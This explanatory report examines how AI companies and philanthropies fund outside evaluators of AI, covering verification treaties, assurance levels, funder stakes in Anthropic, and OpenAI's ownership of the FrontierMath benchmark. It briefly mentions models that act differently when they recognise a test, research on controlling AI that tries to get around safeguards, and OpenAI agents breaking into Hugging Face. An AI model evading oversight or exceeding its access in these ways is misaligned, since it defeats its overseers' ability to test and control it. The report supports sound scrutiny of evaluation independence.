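# Funding ties between AI companies, philanthropies and AI evaluation research

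## What is outside evaluation of AI, and why would a verification agency depend on it?

An AI evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do, how it tends to behave, or how well its safeguards work. Frontier developers are the companies that build the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and they evaluate their own systems. Outside evaluators are organisations separate from the developer that test or review its models or practices. This outside testing depends largely on companies' willingness to take part, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026). *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were expanding the work, amid questions about the state of the science and the field's independence.

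Several groups have proposed international agreements to limit AI development, with a verification agency to check whether states and companies comply. No such agency exists. If governments created one, it would need to distinguish dangerous models from harmless ones, and evaluations are currently the main way to do that.

### One test, from question to use

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) illustrates what a short outside audit can deliver with the example of testing whether a new model could help someone mount a previously unseen kind of cyberattack. The developer lets the evaluator send requests to several versions of the model and switch off the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The evaluator then runs a private set of tasks, some of which require the model to write code that exploits a software flaw. In the simplest design, scoring is mechanical,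 and the score is the share of tasks in which the code breaks into the target. Testers also try by hand to push the model past its limits, a practice called red-teaming.

After three weeks, the evaluator might write, "We found no evidence that the system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks." The developer can cite that sentence when it releases the model. A bad result could lead the developer to add safeguards or delay the release.

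The scoring is mechanical, but somebody had to judge which tasks represent "novel cyberattacks" and how many successes amount to "reliably". The result also depends on how hard the testers tried. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit of this length can miss abilities that take sophisticated prompting to bring out. When a model recognises a test, evaluators must also guess how it would behave unobserved, as Axios reported. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, has described the science as too young for independent evaluations to certify that a system is safe, though it considers them a useful check on companies' claims.

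### Who does the testing

AI companies do most of the evaluation of their models themselves. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes a two-stage process in which internal teams first assess what a model can do and then the safeguards around it. Outside assessors complement both stages where the developer thinks it appropriate. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* lists three forms this outside work takes: assessors run their own evaluations, they review the company's methods, and subject experts try the model on real tasks from their field.

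Outside evaluators come in three main kinds. Non-profits include METR, which studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced AI agents and has piloted risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. Commercial testers sell evaluation as a service, much as cybersecurity firms charge for trying to break into their clients' networks. Government institutes include UK AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. According to Brundage and colleagues, both institutes have tested models before release and found safety problems that the developers then addressed, but most evaluators still get no more access than an ordinary user.

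### The vocabulary of ties and safeguards

A *conflict of interest* exists when a secondary interest, such as money or a job prospect, could bias a professional judgement, whether or not it does. For example, a tester who hopes to work for the company whose model she is testing has a conflict of interest, even if her report is careful and honest.

A *direct tie* consists of money, shares, employment or free services that pass from a developer to an evaluator, as when a developer pays a testing firm's invoice. *In-kind support* is non-cash help, mainly free use of models and computing credits. METR, for example, accepts no funding from AI companies but uses what it calls "significant free tokens" (tokens are the units in which companies meter the use of their models). An *indirect tie* is support from a donor or foundation linked to a developer by wealth, staff or family. For example, Brundage's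 *The Launch of AVERI* names several current and former employees of frontier companies among the donors to the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a think tank that promotes outside auditing.

*Access* means permission to test unreleased models, examine internal records or consult a developer's staff. Only the developer can grant it, so an evaluator cannot get it from a donor.

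A *firewall* is a rule or institution that keeps a funder from influencing the choice of evaluator, the questions, the findings or their publication. For example, METR refuses gifts made by employees of frontier companies or at their direction. AEF-1, a broader standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, sets minimum conditions for calling an AI evaluation independent. Brundage, some of whose colleagues helped write it, regards it as an early "bronze standard".

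Three more terms describe what could go wrong on a larger scale. The *sponsorship effect* is the statistical tendency of studies to reach results or conclusions that suit whoever paid for them. Drug trials, for example, favour a drug more often if its maker funds them. *Capture* occurs when a public body is steered towards the interests or outlook of those it oversees. An aviation regulator that lets a manufacturer certify its own aircraft risks capture, and Brundage and colleagues cite the Boeing 737 MAX disasters as a warning about that kind of deference. *Settled science* means the findings and methods that an agency treats as established and no longer argues over case by case. An example would be the finding that models trained with less than a certain amount of computing are harmless.

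### What the proposed agencies would have to judge

The case for a verification agency begins with distrust between states. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) explains that states may refuse to limit their own AI if they cannot tell whether rivals are doing the same, because limiting it alone could leave them at a strategic disadvantage.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a full treaty text. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit whose researchers expect superintelligence built with anything like present methods to end in human extinction. The treaty proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would halt progress towards AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, possibly for decades. The two governments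 would form an Executive Council. A Coalition Technical Body under the council would run the system day to day, and either government could veto the Technical Body's decisions.

The draft sets its limits by the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. It bans training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. Runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones need neither. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would reach the lower limit in roughly a week and the upper one in about two years.

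Behind these figures lies a good deal of science that the Technical Body would have to supply:

- It could move the thresholds. In an emergency its director could do so at once, for thirty days, after which the Council would have to agree.
- It would keep a list of approved training techniques, and monitored runs could use nothing else.
- It would sort restricted research into "controlled" work, which may continue under supervision, and "prohibited" work, and it could redraw the boundary as the field changed.
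- It would choose the methods for checking what chips are doing. Where no method gave enough assurance, the chips would have to stay off.
- It could require evaluations of permitted models, pick the tests, and use the results to decide whether the thresholds and research limits needed revision. It could also pause a training run that showed "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors".
- It could exempt activities that its director considered safe, including safety evaluations, medical technology and self-driving vehicles.

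Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their numbers are guesses. They would rather limit models by what the models can do, but nobody can confidently predict that before training, so they limit computing power instead. This proxy becomes less accurate as training methods improve. They cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a run of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP after two years would produce a model as capable as one that needed 9 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP at the start. The research ban aims to stop this progress, and the evaluations are meant to detect any that happens anyway. Ending the halt would require an even harder judgement. One suggested condition is an established consensus that methods for keeping superintelligence aligned with human interests work. The Council would make that decision, but it would need someone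 to tell it whether the consensus existed.

The Conditional AI Safety Treaty, set out in *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), is more permissive. It also sets a threshold in computing power, but development above it could continue under oversight. *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty*, a post on the same plan, would have government AI safety institutes decide the central question of how close to losing control is too close. Its example of a passing result is a risk of losing control below 0.002% a year, which it describes as the level accepted for nuclear reactors.

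That is one chance in 50,000. By the usual statistical rule of thumb, showing from operating experience alone that the risk is this low, with 95% confidence, would take about 150,000 years without a failure. A developer would therefore have to rely on test results and arguments about what they imply, and the regulator would need to have settled which tests and arguments to accept. The treaty is less strict than the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft, but on this point it depends more on evaluation science.

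The *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* suggests dividing the work differently, with a council for political decisions, a separate commission for scientific advice, and an agency that sets standards and monitors compliance. Someone would still have to sort AI systems into low, higher, very high and extreme risk. Research on verification does not necessarily answer such questions. For example, *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) catalogues 28 mechanisms for checking whether anyone is doing forbidden research, but takes no position on what the treaty should forbid.

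### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose a scale of four AI Assurance Levels for how much an agency could trust an audit. The costs below are rough estimates, and the dates are forecasts from January 2026.

| Level | Time and access | What the auditor still takes on trust | Readiness and cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; use of several model versions, some internal information | Most of what the company states | Achievable in January 2026; $300,000–600,000 |
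| 2, moderate | Months; deeper model access, internal documents, staff interviews | That the samples are representative and the company is not actively deceiving | Early to mid-2026; $1 million or more |
| 3, high | Several years; full access to models and power to examine anything | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Possibly early 2027, given prompt investment; several million dollars a year |
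| 4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident records, unannounced inspections, several independent teams | That nobody has a wholly new way to cheat and that well-studied cryptography holds | Possibly late 2027, given prompt investment; several million dollars a year |

When the paper appeared, level 1 was the highest level any audit had reached. The paper counts METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first audits to reach it. From level 3 upwards, someone other than the audited company must pay for the audit. Level 4 follows a standard from arms control and should hold up even against a well-resourced party determined to cheat. The paper calls it "treaty-grade" because it is intended for uses such as US–China cooperation on AI safety.

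The levels mainly measure how hard it would be for a company to mislead its auditor. They are less helpful when a test measures the wrong thing, a problem the paper treats separately as a matter of rigour. The paper's example of a level 4 finding is that a company has complied with agreed restrictions on further training "for dangerous capabilities". An auditor could establish that beyond reasonable doubt and still be relying on a poor definition of "dangerous". At present, that definition would come largely from the people who design evaluations.

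### Why a new agency would borrow

A verification agency would have good precedents for counting chips, sealing equipment and watching buildings. The International Atomic Energy Agency does similar work, and Scher and colleagues note that its network includes more than 1,400 surveillance cameras and 23,000 seals. Judging AI models has no comparable tradition. The verification agency would also have little time, because Scher and colleagues' draft gives states 120 days to move large groups of chips into declared facilities, and the agency would need to make decisions about training runs from the outset.

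A verification agency would find qualified people scarcer than methods. Most expertise in frontier AI safety is inside the AI companies, according to a commentary in Fortune (2026). Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier development. Kahn (2026) reported in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* that few people combine the technical and governance skills that auditing needs, and that those who do often get lucrative offers from the companies they would audit. Miles Brundage, AVERI's co-founder, told Kahn that audit teams could mix staff from accounting firms, cybersecurity testers, AI safety non-profits and universities. An international agency would probably recruit from the same places.

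Some of those people came from the developers. Brundage spent seven years at OpenAI. TIME reported that Beth Barnes, who founded METR, left OpenAI in 2022 after three years, partly because she thought a neutral third party should develop evaluations. Public bodies already draw on their expertise. METR has a paid contract to advise the European AI Office on assessing loss-of-control risks, and it works with the UK institute.

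An agency could reduce this dependence over time by training its own staff, recruiting from government institutes and commissioning its own tests. In its first years, though, it would have to rely mostly on outside evaluators. The questions are whether the money, free services and access that connect today's evaluators to frontier developers bias their findings, whether any bias could affect what an agency accepts as settled science, and, if so, which safeguards would prevent that.

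## Who pays for AI safety research, and what do the funders own?

Most of the philanthropic money for AI safety research comes from a married couple, Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. They give through a foundation, Good Ventures, and a separate grantmaker, Coefficient Giving, recommends where most of the money should go. Coefficient, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, also works on global health and animal welfare. It had given away about $7 billion by September 2026, mostly from the couple's fortune, according to *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026). Two months later, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) put the total since 2014 at more than $8 billion.

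Several other large funders also made their money in technology, and some invested in Anthropic when it was new. Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 created a far larger pool of possible donations, almost all of it in Anthropic shares.

### The main funders

The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest for applicants and donors from mid-2026, gives rough figures for what each funder spends on AI safety.

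| Funder | Source of the money | AI safety giving, 2025 | Expected, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Mainly Moskovitz and Tuna | $400 million | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | Wealthy donors whom it advises | $60 million | $350 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Jaan Tallinn, co-founder of Skype | $35 million | $30 million |
| Macroscopic | A Swiss non-profit that also invests for profit | $30 million | $100 million |
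| Schmidt Sciences | Eric and Wendy Schmidt | $10 million | $20 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | A large stake in OpenAI | None | $250 million |

Many of these numbers are guesses. Coefficient's $400 million covers only the grants it has made public, 226 in all. The Longview forecast extrapolates from the first half of the year. The bulletin's $250 million for the OpenAI Foundation is an estimate based on the $130 million in grants the foundation had announced and its plan to spend $1 billion on all its causes. Some money also appears twice, because funders give to one another.

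Including the smaller funds, the bulletin's figures total about $550 million for 2025, nearly three-quarters of it from Coefficient. For 2026, the total would be about $1.8 billion, with about 56% from Coefficient. *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities* (Todd, 2025) had earlier put Coefficient's share at over half. These estimates cover only philanthropy, so they exclude AI companies' spending on their own safety teams and governments' spending on their institutes.

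Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) separately estimates that donors gave about 20 times as much to climate work in 2023 (about $9–15 billion) as to AI safety in 2024. That implies $450–750 million for AI safety, which supports the rough size of the total.

The 2026 forecast is less certain. Coefficient's staff expected to move about $1 billion of Good Ventures' money into AI grants, according to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post. But Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, told Smith that it was on track to give away $2 billion in total, and The Next Web's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* attributed about half of that to global health charities. These two amounts would leave nothing for animal welfare or science, so either at least one of them is too high or the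 $2 billion total is too low.

Coefficient's influence extends beyond its own grants. According to the same recruitment post, dozens of other AI safety funders take its advice, and some of them could give billions. Coefficient also tends to find recipients through its own research instead of waiting for applications, and it closed one open call for proposals because it lacked the staff to run it alongside other work. Researchers with unfashionable ideas may therefore have few other sources of funding.

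Coefficient Giving has also funded some of the tests that evaluators use to examine models before release. It supported Percy Liang at Stanford University in creating Cybench, which measures hacking ability, and it supported LAB-Bench, which measures knowledge relevant to biological risks. It has funded Epoch AI, which publishes data on trends in AI, and work by the think tanks RAND and the Center for a New American Security on enforcing rules through AI chips. Graduates of training programmes that Coefficient supports now work at AI companies, UK AISI and the United Nations. A verification agency would probably use some methods that Coefficient helped fund and receive job applications from people who trained in programmes it supported.

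In the same post, Coefficient conceded that it and Good Ventures held "a concentrated share" of philanthropic funding and asked other donors to correct their blind spots. As an example of its own, it said it had been slow to act when improvements in AI models made technical safety research more worthwhile. It was glad that a smaller fund, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, had already been paying for some of that research.

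Many recipients want no more than a minority of their income from any single source. If a group sets the limit at half, each dollar from another donor lets it accept one more from Good Ventures. Coefficient estimated that the opportunities it could recommend to outside donors were two to five times as cost-effective as the last dollar Good Ventures spent on AI safety. The post was partly promotional, since it invited those donors to use Coefficient's advice, but Coefficient had little reason to invent blind spots of its own.

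Some funding gaps matter especially for an international agency. Todd observed that Good Ventures was not funding, or not fully funding, many think tanks outside the United States that did not want to appear influenced by an American organisation. He thought there were probably more than 20. Governments that distrust American influence might well prefer to hear from such groups, but the field's largest donor is poorly placed to fund them.

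Public money is harder to total. Governments fund their own AI institutes, and some also pay for academic research. Public and philanthropic money can also mix. *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, a 2026 newsletter on AI oversight, describes a $10.9 million safety programme at the US National Science Foundation as a partnership with Open Philanthropy. Berger told Smith that government institutes had struggled to retain staff. He saw a large role for philanthropy in building expertise before governments were ready to regulate, and said regulators could later hire the people it had trained.

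### Early stakes in Anthropic

Moskovitz was among Anthropic's first investors and was a non-voting observer on its board. According to a New York Times report reproduced by Jacobine (2026) in *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy*, he and Tuna transferred his stake to a non-profit in early 2025 so that they would not profit personally from selling the shares. The stake would now be worth billions of dollars. A spokesman for the couple declined to name the non-profit.

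The transfer means the couple no longer stand to profit personally from the shares, but if the non-profit still holds them, the amount it can give away depends on Anthropic's success. Since the couple have not named the non-profit, outsiders cannot check whether it supports evaluators that test Anthropic's models.

Moskovitz has nevertheless criticised the company. He told the New York Times that he and Tuna had invested "to promote safety, not racing", and that Anthropic and its rivals should slow down. His example suggests that owning a stake in a developer need not determine a person's public views, though it is little evidence about the judgements of the grantmakers and researchers his money supports.

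Other safety funders invested too. In May 2021, Anthropic announced its first large funding round, of $124 million, led by Tallinn. The announcement also listed Moskovitz, Eric Schmidt and the Center for Emerging Risk Research, now called Macroscopic. Four of the six funders in the table above therefore have a link to that round. The announcement did not say how much each investor put in, and some may have sold their shares since, so it is evidence of an early connection but not of a current holding.

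Tallinn's case is similar to Moskovitz's. The *AI safety funder bulletin* lists speed limits on AI, liability laws, certificates for data centres and off-switches among his priorities. Most of these restrictions would apply to Anthropic. He also supports SaferAI, which rates developers' safety practices. An investor in a frontier developer can evidently pay for work that would constrain it, although he might also prefer rules that it could meet more easily than its competitors.

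Schmidt has an older link to another developer, Google, which he used to run. His foundation's first AI safety programme awarded $10 million in 27 grants, and the foundation's wider AI work includes research to make the technology more capable. Google holds about 14% of Anthropic and Amazon nearly 15%, according to *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’* (Dina, 2026). A Google shareholder therefore has a small indirect interest in Anthropic.

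Longview, by contrast, mainly advises other people on their giving, so its ties depend on who its clients are. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*, published in early 2026, named Longview among the advisers likely to benefit from donations by Anthropic's staff. Transformer disclosed that Coefficient was its main funder and that Longview had donated to its publisher, so some of the journalism about these ties depends on the same donors.

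### Family and work

The best-known personal link is Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving) and now works at Anthropic. He is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* says he joined Anthropic in January 2025 and reports no evidence that his job has directly influenced Coefficient's grants.

In 2017 Open Philanthropy granted OpenAI $30 million over three years, and Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board. Open Philanthropy's page about the grant disclosed that OpenAI researchers Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Dario's sister, Daniela. The siblings later left OpenAI and helped found Anthropic, where Dario is chief executive.

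In that case, a philanthropy funded a developer. Today the concern is mostly about philanthropies that pay the developer's outside evaluators. But the disclosure shows how few people were involved at the start. Some of them advised the funder, worked for the recipient and shared a home with the person who ran the grantmaker.

At Anthropic, Karnofsky led the 2026 revision of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it will manage the risks of its models. Transformer reported that the new version recommends outside reviews of developers' safety claims by bodies with no financial interest in Anthropic. Karnofsky has also written that many Anthropic employees are socially part of the AI safety community and could become a major source of donations for the kind of non-profits that might do these reviews. Such a non-profit could therefore depend on donations from people with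 large Anthropic shareholdings, even if it held no shares itself.

Berger denies that Coefficient serves Anthropic. "We're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation," he told Smith, adding that Coefficient did not have the same personal stakes in the rivalry between Anthropic and OpenAI. Smith described Coefficient as a favourite of Anthropic executives and expected it to be one of the two main channels for the new AI wealth. If that happens, Coefficient will be tied to Anthropic more through its donors than through Karnofsky's marriage.

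### Redwood Research's uneven income

Redwood Research is an example of what dependence on one funder can mean. It is a non-profit that studies how to keep AI systems under control even if they try to get around their safeguards. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, OpenAI brought in Redwood and METR to analyse the incident. Redwood's chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt, and two METR researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices, according to The Next Web.

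Two years earlier Redwood had almost no new income. *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, citing Redwood's tax filings, gives revenue of about $10 million in 2023 and $22,060 in 2024. Redwood spent $2.9 million in 2024, almost all of it from savings. Its assets had fallen from $12 million to $6.5 million in two years, which left enough for a little over two more years at the same rate of spending.

These figures may be unreliable, because the newsletter also claims that Coefficient has distributed only about $336 million across all causes since 2011, when the real total is more than 20 times as high. Even if the Redwood numbers are right, they probably exaggerate the disruption. American non-profits generally record an unconditional multi-year grant as revenue in the year the donor commits to it, so a large grant in 2023 could have been meant to pay for 2024 as well.

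In November 2025 Coefficient awarded Redwood $36,566,000, more than 12 times what Redwood had spent in 2024. The grant was larger than everything the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave to AI safety in 2025. If Coefficient did not renew it, Redwood would find it very hard to replace the money from other philanthropies, and its managers would be aware of this even if Coefficient never made a threat.

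The direction of any bias is hard to predict, however. Coefficient's main donors had invested in Anthropic, and Redwood was investigating Anthropic's rival, OpenAI, so a desire to please the donors could as easily have made the report harsher as gentler. Berger responds to the general worry about bias by saying that Redwood's work "clearly would not exist without philanthropic support". He may well be right, since the alternatives in 2025 were to take more money from AI companies or to shrink. That is a strong reason to fund Redwood, but Redwood still depends on its donors.

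### The new fortunes

Anthropic began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. It had sold shares at $83 each and raised $81.3 billion, the largest amount in any initial public offering (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). The sale valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) described three pools of shares that could go to charity.

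| Pool | Who provides the shares | Estimated value | When the money could move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | The company | $74 billion at $87.64 a share | No timetable announced |
| Employee giving programme | Staff ($23 billion) and the company ($53 billion) | $76 billion at $95 a share | Mostly from spring 2027 |
| Founders' pledges | The seven co-founders | $112 billion at $83 a share | In stages, up to November 2027 |

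Anthropic wholly owns the Public Benefit Fund, a company that started with 5% of Anthropic's shares. The board may add another 2% each time Anthropic's value rises by half above a set baseline, according to Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026). The announcement mentions large donations to traditional non-profits and direct payments to particular groups of people as possible uses. If the fund paid an evaluator, that would be a direct financial tie between the evaluator and Anthropic.

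The employee programme is harder to classify. About half of Anthropic's staff take part. The company adds three shares for each one that longer-serving employees pledge and one for each that newer employees pledge, so Anthropic provides three-quarters of the total under the more generous match. An evaluator that accepts gifts from individual employees but refuses company money would need to decide how to treat the match.

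Anthropic's founders have promised to give away 80% of their shares. In its filing for the offering, the company calls these pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and the founders have not settled the amounts, timing or recipients. Transformer valued the pledges at $37.8 billion in February 2026, when investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion. Nine months later, the pledges were worth about three times as much on paper.

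Most of this money cannot reach evaluators yet. Dina reported that staff could sell 10% of their shares on the first day of trading, but restrictions on the rest last up to 180 days for most holders and up to a year for the founders. Donors may also put shares into a donor-advised fund, an account that lets them take a tax deduction now and choose a charity later. Canelakes noted that these funds have no annual payout requirement, so the shares could stay there for years.

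AI safety will also get only part of the pool. Some of Anthropic's early gifts went to food banks and a homeless shelter in the San Francisco area, and many of its employees are interested in global health or animal welfare. But the pool is so large that a small part would be enough to change the field. The first two rows of the table contain about 1.6 billion shares, so a one-dollar change in the share price changes their value by about $1.6 billion, roughly three times what philanthropists gave to AI safety in 2025.

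OpenAI has not listed its shares. In September 2026 it ruled out doing so that year, as The National's *OpenAI rules out 2026 IPO as Sam Altman flags AI safety risks* (2026) reported. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026), by December OpenAI was planning to list in the first half of 2027 and had cut the valuation it was seeking from at least $1.4 trillion to $1.25 trillion because investors were less interested than expected.

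The OpenAI Foundation can make grants without waiting for the listing. OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba runs its team for what it calls AI resilience, which covers biosecurity, cybersecurity and the safety of AI models. The Foundation is legally a non-profit, but some evaluators count it as part of the developer. The non-profit evaluator Transluce does so in its *Independence and Transparency Policy*, because largely the same people govern the Foundation and the company.

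Nan Ransohoff, who works at the payments company Stripe, estimated in May 2026 that the Foundation and Anthropic's founders and staff together had about $370 billion to give away. Spending 10% of it a year would add $37 billion to annual giving. Berger compared that to four or five Gates Foundations, though he noted it would be less than a tenth of all American philanthropy. The estimate assumed both companies would go public as planned, and so far only Anthropic has.

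### An example: Transluce

Transluce builds tools for studying how AI models behave and publishes evaluations of them. In 2025 it got 32% of its revenue from Anthropic employees and 6% from OpenAI employees, all as donations without conditions. It received nothing from the companies themselves and had carried out no paid evaluations by November 2026. These figures are more precise than most evaluators publish, and they allow a rough estimate of how a fall in the two companies' share prices would affect Transluce's revenue.

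If the shares of both companies lost half their value and employees halved their gifts as a result, Transluce would lose 19% of its revenue, half of the 38% that came from those gifts. If only Anthropic's employees cut back, it would lose 16%. Its other supporters, who provided the remaining 62%, would need to give almost a third more to make up for a 19% loss.

A loss of that size would hurt Transluce but probably not force it to close. Gifts may also fall by less than share prices, because some employees will have sold shares before the drop or will give a fixed amount each year. But the total loss could be larger, because the calculation leaves out cuts by other donors, some of whom may own AI shares too.

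The listing could also make Transluce more dependent on gifts from the two companies' employees. If those gifts tripled once the employees could sell their shares, and Transluce's other income stayed the same, they would make up 65% of its revenue. If the gifts then halved, its revenue would fall by 32%. Transluce would still have more money than in 2025, but it would probably have hired people based on the larger budget.

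### Would scrutiny shrink when AI valuations fall?

The Next Web argued more broadly in September 2026 that the money for independent scrutiny increasingly comes from shares in the companies under scrutiny. If those shares fell, there would be less money to audit AI just as the case for auditing it grew stronger.

The first half of this argument is plausible for the new money, but the second half depends on why the shares fell. The need for outside testing would rise after a serious accident, or after evidence that a company had hidden a danger. It might also rise if companies with less cash cut their own safety teams. But if shares fell because AI progress had slowed, evaluators might have fewer new dangers to look for. If investors sold because a rival had released a better model, the industry as a whole would need as much testing as before.

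Effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct donations to where they do the most good, has lost a funder before. Sam Bankman-Fried, who owned the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, had promised large grants through his Future Fund. When FTX collapsed in 2022, charities lost money they had counted on, and some had to return grants they had already received. Transformer reported that, unlike with FTX, nobody would claw back gifts from shares that Anthropic employees had earned legitimately, even if the AI industry collapsed. Evaluators could still lose donations they were expecting.

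The main reply is that funders do not all depend on the same shares. Moskovitz made his fortune at Facebook and Tallinn made his first at Skype, long before Anthropic existed. Governments pay from taxes. Even among technology companies, share prices can diverge. On 23 November 2026, according to Canelakes, the Nasdaq rose about 6% after Nvidia reinstated its chief executive, while Anthropic's shares fell 1.4%. One day of trading is weak evidence that Anthropic's shares move independently of other technology shares.

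This reply is stronger for 2025 than it may be for later years, because in 2025 Good Ventures dominated the field's funding and the OpenAI Foundation gave nothing to AI safety. The Foundation is expected to give $250 million in 2026, about 14% of the bulletin's total for that year. Even if OpenAI's value halved and the Foundation halved its grants, the field would lose only about 7% of that total.

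The balance could shift quickly after that. At $87.64 a share, the Public Benefit Fund and the employee programme together hold about $144 billion. If 1% of this went to AI safety each year and everyone else gave what the bulletin expects for 2026, just over half of all philanthropic funding for the field would come from developers' shares. This is an illustration, and nobody has announced such a plan.

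The older fortunes are also partly tied to AI. Facebook's parent company, Meta, and Google both develop AI models, and Google owns part of Anthropic. A loss of confidence in Anthropic alone would do little harm to donors with money in Meta or Google, but a loss of confidence across the industry could hurt them all. Donors who moved their wealth into other kinds of assets would be better protected. So would evaluators that kept a couple of years' spending in reserve, as Redwood did in 2024.

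Public funding best protects evaluators against a fall in AI share prices, because a government can keep paying them when markets are down. It carries political risks, however, and cannot expand quickly because qualified staff are scarce.

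## What do AI companies pay for or give to evaluators directly?

AI companies also support evaluators without going through a philanthropy. They pay for tests of their models, commission benchmarks (standard sets of problems for comparing models), contribute to joint research funds, and give evaluators free use of models or computing credits. Most of the sums are confidential, and one evaluator can have several of these ties at once.

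| Kind of support | What the evaluator gets | What the company gets | How the company could apply pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid evaluation | A fee, and often early use of the model | Findings it can act on or cite at release | Hire someone else next time |
| Commissioned benchmark | Money to build a test it could not otherwise afford | A new measure of progress, and sometimes ownership of the problems | Restrict who sees the problems or learns about the deal |
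| Grant from a joint fund | Research money without a single company as client | Research it can use, and credit for supporting it | Influence the fund's topics or its choice of grantees |
| Free model use or credits | Larger or cheaper tests | More testing of its models at low cost | Cut the allowance |

### How OpenAI came to own a mathematics benchmark

The best-documented case is FrontierMath, a benchmark from the non-profit Epoch AI. Its original mathematics problems typically take a specialist several hours, and the hardest take several days. The investor Nat Friedman paid for a pilot. Epoch then approached several possible funders for the full version, and OpenAI agreed to pay.

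According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned 300 problems and owns them. Epoch may test any company's models on them and publish the results, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to show the problems to anyone else.

More than 60 mathematicians wrote the problems, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. To prevent leaks, Epoch asked them to sign confidentiality agreements and avoid emailing the problems. Many did not know that OpenAI was paying or that it would see their work. The contract barred Epoch from naming OpenAI publicly without permission. It allowed Epoch to tell contributors that the sponsor was an AI company, but Epoch told only some of them.

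Epoch announced the benchmark in November 2024, when the best models solved about 2% of the problems. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its new o3 model had scored 25.2%. Epoch had asked for permission to name OpenAI as its sponsor before the November announcement, but received it only shortly before the o3 launch. On the day of the launch, Epoch added an acknowledgement of OpenAI's support to its paper. The acknowledgement did not mention that OpenAI owned the problems and could see most of the solutions. Epoch explained this in January 2025, after contributors and other researchers had objected.

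Gary Marcus, a prominent sceptic of the industry's claims, told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI's presentation of o3 was "manipulative and disgraceful". He wanted the company to disclose its business arrangements with Epoch and whether it had trained on the FrontierMath problems, directly or indirectly. OpenAI researcher Nat McAleese replied publicly that the company had not used FrontierMath data to guide the development of o3 at all. Epoch said it had a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train on the problems, but outsiders could not check whether OpenAI kept to it.

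The contributors' complaint was justified, and Epoch AI accepted it, writing that its communication with them "should have been more systematic and transparent". A separate question was whether OpenAI's access had inflated the o3 score. Epoch could not yet verify the score because it had not finished the problem set it needed to do so.

### What a held-out set can detect

If a model has seen the answer to a problem during training, it may be able to repeat the answer without being able to solve the problem. Even without training on the answers, a company can inflate a score by running many experimental versions of a model on the benchmark and keeping whichever does best. The score then rises faster than the model's general ability.

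Evaluators guard against both by holding out some problems and their answers, then comparing the model's score on those problems with its score on the rest. If the held-out score is much lower, the company has probably benefited from its access.

Epoch planned a held-out set of 50 problems. OpenAI would receive the questions but not the solutions, so it could not simply give a model the answers. It could still have paid mathematicians to solve the problems, though that would have been expensive. Hiding the questions as well gives better protection, and Epoch later did this for some problems in Tier 4, a harder set that OpenAI also funded.

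Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the 237 unpublished main-set problems for which OpenAI had solutions, and 42% of the 53 for which Epoch had kept the solutions back. In Tier 4, the model did better on the problems OpenAI could not see, solving 55% of those 20 and 25% of the 28 OpenAI could see. Neither difference was statistically significant.

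These results don't show that OpenAI gained from its access, but a small gain could easily have gone undetected. With only 53 held-out problems in the main set, a gap of up to about 15 percentage points could be due to chance. To detect a five-point advantage, an evaluator would need to hold out far more problems, and the sponsor would get fewer problems for the same money.

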